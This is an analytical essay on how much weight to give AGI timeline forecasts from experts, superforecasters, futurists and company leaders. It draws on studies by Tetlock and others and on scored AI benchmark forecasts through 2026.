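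Thinking style did separate better forecasters from worse ones in Tetlock's study. He called people who apply one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs" and people who combine many small, sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes", and the foxes were more accurate. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the hedgehogs predicted too much change. Later evidence gives less reason to discount an AGI forecaster for having a grand theory. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists a correlation of about 0.35 between the fox-hedgehog scale and accuracy in Tetlock's study, but only 0.09 in the later tournament that produced the superforecasters.

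The same collection reports that, among Tetlock's experts, calibration inside the specialty correlated 0.39 with calibration outside it, and discrimination correlated 0.31. Good forecasters in one field tend to be good in another, but the correlation is modest. At 0.39, someone in the top 2 percent for calibration in their own field would, on average, be only around the top 22 percent outside it. Ramez Naam's early insight into solar costs deserves an even larger discount when he forecasts AI, because one famous success is much less reliable evidence of skill than dozens of scored forecasts.

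### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Most of Tetlock's questions had answers within five years, while many AGI forecasts look decades ahead. Tetlock had also collected a few longer forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them after the 25-year forecasts from 1997 came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. Forecasters counted as experts if the topic was a large part of their careers or, in 1997, if they had written about it.

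The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057, so the experts' error was about 40 percent smaller. On borders, the experts did no better (0.097 against 0.092 for the others), and everyone's error grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons when forecasts looked further ahead.

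This is the best evidence that knowing a subject can help over 25 years, but it is limited. There were only 15 experts on nuclear weapons. The comparison treats 126 combinations of country and time span as separate cases, yet the ten in which something happened all came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, with five from Pakistan alone. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against imagined histories and showed that a single different event could change the result. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

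If the difference between the two topics is real, it matters which of them AGI resembles. A bomb program needs reactors or centrifuges, years of work and a determined government, and a specialist can follow all of these. Borders move with wars and political collapses, which are harder to see coming. AGI partly resembles a bomb program, because outsiders can estimate the computing power and money going into it. But the specialists of 1988 had already seen several countries build nuclear weapons, while nobody has yet seen AGI built.

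### Publishing on a topic

Tetlock's forecasters worked mostly from their own judgment. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative gave researchers data and let them use any method. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of US figures on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, and racial and gender bias, and forecast the next 12 months of the measures they chose. Six months later, 120 teams forecast the remaining six months with newer data. Teams could choose measures their members had or had not studied, so the study compares forecasts inside and outside a specialty.

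As a group, the social scientists were no more accurate than 802 members of the public who saw the same data. They did better on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, political polarization and two measures of gender bias) and about the same on the other eight. They were also compared with three simple methods: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds random steps. They beat all three on only one measure in the first round and five in the second.

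Teams with a member who had published on the topic forecast it more accurately, as did teams with experience in forecasting competitions. Each advantage accounted for 1 percent or less of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy depended far more on what the teams were forecasting, because some measures were harder to predict than others. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition and built no model from the data. Their first-round forecasts were not significantly better than the public's, while teams that used the data did somewhat better than the public. Specialists may do better when they have good data and use it, and lose most of their advantage when they rely on general ideas about their field. The pandemic had just begun, which makes this an unusually hard test, though that might not be a drawback for a reader interested in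 AGI.

More recent forecasts were also more accurate. Teams that took part in both rounds forecast the same six months twice, and their second forecasts, made with half a year of additional data, had errors about 22 percent smaller. A recent AGI forecast from someone in a neighboring field may therefore deserve as much weight as an older one from a specialist, at least if as much news arrived between the two forecasts as in the first half of the pandemic.

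### Status, citations and field

Specialists have an advantage on technical questions. Cooke and Goossens report that teachers and students differed on technical items but not on general knowledge. This doesn't mean that more eminent people in a field will do better than less eminent ones.

In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, quarantine and related fields rated how well they and each of the others in their workshop would do on five to ten factual questions from their field. In some of the six workshops, held in Australia and New Zealand, most participants had only just met and based their ratings on introductions of about a minute. They still largely agreed about who the experts were, and their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them (correlations of 0.68 to 0.94). The ratings generally rose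 with experience and, less consistently, with publications and qualifications.

The ratings were a poor guide to who got the answers right. The relationship between status and accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop, but each had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship, and the results mostly leaned in the experts' favor. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted by size, was a little under 0.2, so status may have helped slightly but would account for less than 4 percent of the differences in accuracy. Discussion helped more. Participants in every workshop were more accurate on average after discussing the questions, and the group's average answer was usually at least as good as that of its most highly regarded member.

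*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) had a larger sample. DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 people to do a simple online task under 18 conditions, such as higher pay or comparison with others. They told behavioral economists, other economists and psychologists the results for three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. Of the 314 academics they asked, 208 gave complete answers. They also collected forecasts of the same 15 results from PhD students, undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers.

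Academic rank, citations, field and having written about the topic did not improve the forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do best.

People without academic training were worse at predicting how much work each condition would produce, but just as good at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. Online workers were the worst group at predicting amounts, yet the ranking from their average forecasts correlated 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the academics' average. If AI forecasts work the same way, outsiders could be trusted to say which abilities will come first but not when. They could put every milestone in the right order but ten years too late because they misjudged the general speed of progress. Academics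 in this study also had three known results to anchor their predictions of amounts, and AGI forecasters have none.

The table gives the correlations with accuracy that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected. A positive number means that the trait goes with better forecasts.

| What one knows about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions in forecasting tournaments | 0.30 to 0.75 |
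| Calibration in own specialty (measured against calibration outside it) | 0.39 |
| Score on a test of political knowledge | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Citation record (h-index) | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| How relevant the forecaster considers their own expertise | 0.09 |

These numbers come from studies that used different measures, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between past accuracy and everything on a résumé is large. Some analysts weight experts by citations or by asking colleagues whose opinion should count most. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) reports the criticism that such weights produce inaccurate results and tend to leave out people from industry. For AGI, that would exclude the staff of the leading laboratories, who publish little of what they know.

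DellaVigna and Pope also found that people's accuracy on a single test condition helped predict their accuracy on the others. Non-experts who came 100 points closer to the truth on one condition were on average 30 points closer on the others. For the academics the figure was only 9 points, probably because they differed less from one another. The top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, chosen by their accuracy on a test condition and their effort, were 15 percent more accurate than the academics.

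### Whether superforecasters beat experts

Superforecasters are chosen only for their past accuracy, so they should beat the experts if past accuracy is a better guide than credentials. The best-known evidence is a claim that they were 30 percent more accurate than US intelligence analysts who could read classified material. David Ignatius reported a leaked version of the claim in the *Washington Post* in 2013. An unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues gives the details, and the Arb review criticizes it in detail.

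Goldstein and colleagues compared the analysts' forecasts on 139 geopolitical questions with those of the Good Judgment Project, the research team that discovered the superforecasters. The analysts used a prediction market, in which people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. Their market had an average error of 0.23 on a version of the Brier score, compared with 0.15 for the project's best method, which is about 35 percent lower.

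But this method drew on thousands of participants, only a few dozen of whom were superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

The project's method of combining forecasts also helped. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests, then "extremized" the average by pushing it toward 0 or 100 percent. Averages tend to be too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. A common formula raises the odds to a power such as 1.5, which turns an average of 80 percent into 89 percent. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.04 to about 0.01 without any new information. If it does not happen, the error rises from 0.64 to 0.79.

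The review also compares the analysts' prediction market with one used by some of the project's forecasters, and the two were about equally accurate. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. So most or all of the 35 percent could be due to the project's better way of combining forecasts. Applying that method to the analysts' own forecasts would settle the matter, but nobody has done so. Other explanations are possible, since the project paid its forecasters in gift cards and people with access to secrets may trust those secrets too much. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2 percent of it.

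Even if the generalists had really beaten the analysts, that would not have shown that they could beat specialists. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, pointed out in reply to the review that analysts chose which questions to answer. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the ruble, in which case the study compared generalists with people forecasting outside their own field.

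A fair test would compare a group of superforecasters with a group of specialists and combine each group's forecasts in the same way. A review by technicalities and colleagues found only one such study, an unpublished extension of a project on disease forecasts. The review predates the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared superforecasters with specialists on AI and other risks. In the disease study, the top forecasters were about 3 percent more accurate, which is too small a difference to justify preferring either group. Superforecasters may still be cheaper, because they will answer questions on any subject, while each new subject needs its own specialists.

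The review suggested that AI might be different, because predicting how capabilities grow with computing power requires some understanding of machine learning. It proposed recruiting machine-learning researchers who like forecasting and keeping the most accurate, but with only 40 percent confidence in the idea. This approach avoids having to choose between knowledge and a record of accuracy, since some people will have both.

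### Futurists and old AI forecasts

Futurists are harder to score than experts or generalists. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on forecasting, notes that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to grade. Others can't be checked because the necessary information was never public or nobody measures it reliably any more.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a partial exception, since his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded 147 of the 2009 predictions himself and counted 127 (86 percent) as correct or "essentially correct", a label that allowed for a delay of a year or two. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford University, divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them. The volunteers were much less generous. When he repeated the exercise for 2019, the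 volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false.

Much of the dispute is about wording. Kurzweil wrote that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewelry by 2009. Such products existed by then but few people wore them, so the prediction's grade depends on whether the grader asks if the technology had arrived or if ordinary people wore it. In many of Kurzweil's misses, as in this one, engineers could build the technology but few people used it. Such errors matter a great deal when forecasting a date that depends on adoption, such as the full automation of labor, and less when forecasting when a laboratory will first build a capable system.

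Since 1999 Kurzweil has also predicted that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. That date was far earlier than most researchers expected at the time, and it now falls within the two to three years that Demis Hassabis gave in October 2026. If it proves right, Kurzweil will have done better than nearly all the specialists on the most important prediction, despite his poor record on most others. The volunteers' grades would still have been a better guide to what to believe in 1999, because a reader then could not have known which of his predictions would prove right.

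*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, analyzed 95 forecasts of human-level AI from the 1950s onward. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, whenever the forecast was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. This may be because experts know nothing useful about the date, or because non-experts get their dates from experts, directly or through the press. If non-experts do get their dates from experts, their agreement isn't further evidence for those dates, and comparing the two groups can't show whether expertise helps.

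The research group AI Impacts later divided the same collection into more categories and found differences that the broad label "expert" had hidden. People working specifically on AGI, and futurists, gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, while people outside these groups gave later ones. Either better evidence or self-selection could explain the early dates, as with the laboratory staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed. The collection also contains only published statements, and people with a striking date are more likely to publish than people who have no idea when AGI will arrive.

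Insiders have made bad forecasts. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who also won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. It is easy to read too much into such failures, because until AGI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. A forecast of 1985 has failed, but a forecast of 2090 has not, even though it would be more than 60 years off if AGI arrived next year. On questions about AI that do have answers, Todd found that recent misses have mostly come from expecting slower progress than occurred.

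### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the name "trespassers" to people who are competent in one field and pass judgment on questions in another where they lack competence. His examples include Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who made claims about vitamin C that medical researchers rejected.

Ballantyne argues that competence in a field requires the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it. Trespassers, who judge questions outside their own field, lack at least one of these. They often have trouble noticing this, because judging whether one understands a field takes some of the same skills as understanding it. Success in their own field also gives them confidence they have not earned in another. He concludes that people should be much less sure of their opinions on questions that cross into other fields.

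Someone who judges questions outside their own field has two possible defenses. Either the field's experts have no evidence that would change an informed outsider's mind, or the outsider's skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks people can seldom show either. Superforecasters could make a reasonable case for the second, unlike a physicist who has never made a scored forecast, because they have practiced putting probabilities on events, a skill that isn't specific to any one field, and their accuracy has been measured.

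Tetlock's dilettantes, who forecast outside their own fields, did no worse than the specialists. The finding is better explained by how little predictive knowledge the specialists had, so I would not take it to refute the argument that experts forecast less well outside their field.

 

Outsiders forecast about as well as a field's experts when those experts cannot predict the outcome either, but much worse in a field like medicine, where experts often can. Outsiders were less accurate than specialists on nuclear weapons, where the specialists knew something useful.

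No single field covers the whole question of when AGI will arrive. LEAP's definition, for example, sets conditions on both ability and cost. A machine-learning researcher knows most about whether a capable enough system can be built, an economist about costs and wages, and people in the professions about what their work involves. Each of them trespasses, in Ballantyne's sense, when giving a single date. His advice would apply to AI researchers who forecast the end of human jobs as much as to economists who forecast the limits of neural networks. Asking each group only about the part it knows would avoid some of the problem, but whoever combined the answers would be trespassing too.

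### Regular patterns and feedback

Whether a field has predictive knowledge to offer depends on how its experts learn. Two psychologists had long disagreed about expert intuition: Daniel Kahneman, who had studied its errors, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes among firefighters and others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment has signs that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the expert has learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's feeling of confidence is not a good guide to whether these conditions hold.

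Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they learn the next day whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues use the same example and warn against assuming that experience improves forecasts as much where feedback is weak. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition well, which would explain Tetlock's results. Someone who makes 25-year forecasts won't learn how the first one turned out until near the end of their career.

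The only feedback anyone has had on forecasts of when AGI will arrive is that some predicted dates were too early, and no one has had the chance to learn which signs come shortly before it. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, a gut feeling that AGI is five years away deserves no special trust, whether it comes from an AI researcher, a superforecaster or a company leader.

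Kahneman and Klein also observe that the same professional can have real expertise in some tasks and none in others. AI researchers get feedback within days or weeks on many of their predictions, such as how a change will affect a training run. Those who have trained several generations of models have also seen how performance tends to grow with computing power and data. Their intuition about the next model may be very good, but it becomes less reliable with each step away from that experience, first to models several generations ahead, then to systems that do research by themselves, and then to effects on the whole economy.

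Superforecasters have learned the outcomes of hundreds of their forecasts within months, which is good training in calibration. But most of those forecasts were about geopolitics, where governments usually keep doing what they were doing, and a habit of expecting little change may mislead them when a technology is improving quickly. Economists can draw on regular patterns in how earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, spread. There are only a few such cases, and they took decades, so economists know them mainly from reading.

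When the two conditions aren't met, a person's intuition can't be trusted, but a forecast can also rest on an explicit argument that other people can check. Kahneman and Klein note that simple formulas tend to beat human judgment where the signs are weak, because a formula uses them consistently. Tetlock's extrapolation rules and the Forecasting Collaborative's trend lines fit this pattern. A formula can extend the trend on an AI benchmark to estimate the year models will reach a certain score, but a person has to judge which score amounts to AGI, and no forecaster has had practice at that.

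## Scored forecasts of AI progress by researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

Researchers, superforecasters and company leaders have put dates and numbers on many AI events nearer than AGI, and a good share of those forecasts have now come due. It is fairly clear which groups came closest, but it is harder to tell why, because most of the results come from a few years in which AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected.

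### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 169 people made forecasts about pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, typically from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone before discussing their answers in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the merged groups argued and forecast again. They offered prizes for accuracy on the questions resolving in 2024 and 2030.

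By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. The institute's analyses also treat experts forecasting outside their own field as a separate group. If the comparison includes them, they were at most 0.18 standard deviations less accurate than experts forecasting within their field, which fits Tetlock's finding that dilettantes lost little accuracy outside their specialties. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

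Individual forecasters still scored worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster who gives an unlikely event a 5 percent chance is penalized slightly when it doesn't happen, while the no-change rule is not. For slow-moving quantities, people tend to adjust the trend on a hunch, which adds error unless the hunch contains real information.

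Hunches differ from person to person, so they largely cancel out in the median of many forecasts. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. It may have been slightly better than the no-change rule but was no better than the trend.

The two groups differed most on AI. The questions covered three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also covered when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcomes.

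| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, but the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the other group did. The experts still did not expect the olympiad gold until 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

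A reader who starts with even odds on which group understands AI better can multiply those odds, for each outcome, by the ratio of the experts' probability to the other group's. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who had foreseen it would have done well on every question. If the outcomes amount to a single surprise, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1.

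The climate questions give another reason for caution. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. On all six technology questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on the four AI questions but less accurate on the two climate ones. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and this looks like insight whenever the technology does well.

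A larger test comes in 2030. On one question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, the experts gave a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

### A year forecast by people who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, analyzed the results. Most respondents read the newsletter or had seen it on the social network X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group as a whole expected much faster progress than LEAP's experts, whose median date for AGI is 2050.

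The figures in parentheses below include OpenAI's o3 model. The organizers updated their reference numbers several weeks after opening the survey, so some people answered before the update.

| Quantity | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
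| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

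The forecasters did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and reasonably well on SWE-bench and OSWorld. They missed the Cybench score by 20 points. Based on the reasons a few dozen people gave, Epoch AI suspects that some ignored the existing trend because they thought the test was hard. Others expected companies to hold back high scores because those scores might suggest that their models were dangerous.

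SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions had capped the scores. But its later page, *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), reports OpenAI's view that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Flaws in the benchmark may therefore explain some of the forecasters' error.

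The largest miss was on revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies growth of about 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the gap came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year, faster than the doubling or tripling that many forecasters had in mind. The old figure and the low growth rate each account for about half of the miss, measured as a ratio.

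The forecasters also gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the cybersecurity risk from its models, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the three outcomes were independent, the forecasts imply only a 12 percent chance of that result, which again suggests that the forecasters tended to expect slower progress than occurred.

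Within the group, however, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate overall as the others, though they forecast higher benchmark scores. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but not significantly so. Benchmark results mostly landed near the median forecast, so the most bullish forecasters often guessed too high.

A good score one year also did not guarantee a good forecast the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had finished third among the 421, published new predictions on January 14, 2026. By February she thought her software engineering predictions were much too conservative, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

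### LEAP's forecasts against 2026 outcomes

LEAP provides a better comparison because all the groups answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. Few of its questions have resolved so far, but models have already exceeded several of the forecasts for the end of 2026.

In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent.

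The experts clearly underestimated the pace of progress, but the apparent five-year error is uncertain because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2's score of 33 percent means it solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six.

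METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

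The experts' median implied that task length would double about every seven months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted in 2025 that it would double about every 170 days over the next two years, at least on METR's measure for 50 percent reliability. At that rate, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 4.2 hours by the end of 2026. Even 4.2 hours was probably too low. Todd had forecast six hours, and in late October he thought his forecast was on track.

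Revenue also beat the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Twenty-three percent of the LEAP experts expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most, had forecast only 32 percent for the end of 2026.

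Todd gives two reasons for his misses. First, progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he added points when he should have multiplied. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months, adding gives 6 percent after another six months, while doubling gives 8. The difference is small at first but very large after two years. Doubling must stop as scores near 100 percent, but FrontierMath scores got most of the way there before that happened. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

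Trend extrapolation is harder to apply to AI than it sounds, partly because forecasts of AI benchmarks depend on which years the trend covers and whether it is a straight line or a curve. The rule that won in the 2022 tournament was applied mostly to slow-moving quantities, for which nearly any reasonable trend line gives a similar answer.

Not every forecast was too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

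### Accuracy and the luck of direction

In Todd's overall ranking, company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public last. The groups that ranked higher had also expected faster progress. In a period of fast progress, the ranking would look much the same whether the leaders had real insight or always predicted that advances would come soon.

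Suppose a group knows nothing about AI but always predicts that progress will beat the trend. If progress is equally likely to run above or below the trend in any two-year period, this group will score best in half of all periods. A reader who scores it on thirty benchmarks during a fast period will count thirty successes, but all of them result from the same chance event, which is that the period was fast.

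If the errors on n questions all correlate with one another by r, the questions contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and forty such outcomes would also be worth about 1.2. The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to move together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability. More benchmarks from the same two years would therefore do little to show which group to trust. Results from a period when AI progress slowed would help much more.

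Older forecasts suggest that a group's errors can change from one period to another. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their timing "just right" overall. By then, AI had begun to write high school essays but could not yet fold laundry. Someone who concluded from the past few years that researchers always expect progress too late, and so moved all the 2016 dates earlier, would have made those forecasts worse.

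However, forecasters were underestimating AI progress even before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier tournament on the public forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, despite money prizes and practice at forecasting.

The case for discounting superforecasters on AI is stronger than the case for trusting company leaders. Superforecasters made the same kind of error in 2022 and in LEAP, despite several years and much news in between. A habit of expecting little change, learned on geopolitical questions, would explain the error. But they may be correcting it. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability was 2028, two years before the experts' median, and they also expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did.

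### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. This record is much better than their reputation for hype suggests, but Todd compared general impressions of what they had said rather than scoring a fixed list of statements.

Other people who graded public statements came to the opposite conclusion. One is jessicata, who collects and grades predictions from researchers, executives and commentators in a yearly series of posts. In *2025 in AI predictions*, eight of the eleven graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI progress that year. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another prediction was that the best score on a hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam would be 75 percent, when it was 37.2. Of the other three, one was too pessimistic,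 one was partly right and one was correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, who had predicted what AI would fail to do.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) similarly showed one success among five settled forecasts as of September 2026. The four misses, by Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, all gave dates that were too early. The success was AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance.

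These verdicts are compatible with Todd's because the graders chose different forecasts. Todd mostly scored large groups' typical answers to questions that someone else had written. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, and jessicata points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. It is quite possible that typical forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress while the most quotable ones overestimate it. Neither list of public statements can show how accurate company leaders are as a group, because nobody decided in advance which leaders and statements to include.

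Grading statements as right or wrong also hides how wrong they were. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Both lists count this as a miss, though people disagree about whether he meant lines of code, code that companies actually use, or only code at Anthropic. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was perhaps about a year early. Hinton's miss was much larger. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. The ledger gives both forecasts the same grade, but a reader using them to judge an AGI date would want to weigh them very differently.

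Company leaders, who need investors and staff, also have reasons to say AGI is coming soon whether or not they believe it, and they seem to face few consequences for missing a date. Participants in the 2022 tournament could win prizes for accuracy, but nobody offers executives anything similar. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's March 2025 article, argued that leaders' statements should therefore count as weak evidence. The reader noted that Amodei had forecast something much like AGI in two to three years and was still saying two to three years twenty months later, when his first forecast implied 4 to 16 months. Similarly, Musk said in 2024 that he expected superhuman AI in 2025, and in 2025 he said it would come in 2026 "for sure" if not that year.

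A leader whose AGI date keeps moving back as time passes reveals little about what they know, because they would say AGI was equally far off in any year. Shane Legg, by contrast, gave a 50 percent chance in 2025 of AGI within three years, by 2028, and in November 2026 his date was still 2028 and his probability had risen. His forecast may still be wrong, but anyone will be able to check it within two years if his "Minimal AGI" is clear enough to recognize.

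If leaders consistently predict dates that are too early, readers could correct for that bias instead of ignoring their forecasts. Todd's rule offers one correction, but it is based on forecasts made months ahead, so applying it to AGI is a long extrapolation. If developments take one to three times as long as leaders predict, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. If developments instead arrive up to a year late, however far ahead the forecast, the range would be late 2028 to late 2030. Six-month forecasts can't distinguish between these patterns, because under both, a development predicted in six months would arrive in six to eighteen. Both ranges are far earlier than LEAP's median of 2050, so the correction narrows the gap between the two groups only a little.

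The correction also assumes that the bias would stay the same if progress slowed. If leaders say "soon" because it helps their companies, they would keep saying it during a slowdown, and events would fall much further behind their forecasts than they did in 2025 and 2026. Musk's repeated promises of fully self-driving cars, another of the commenter's examples, show how this can happen when a technology takes longer than its makers hoped.

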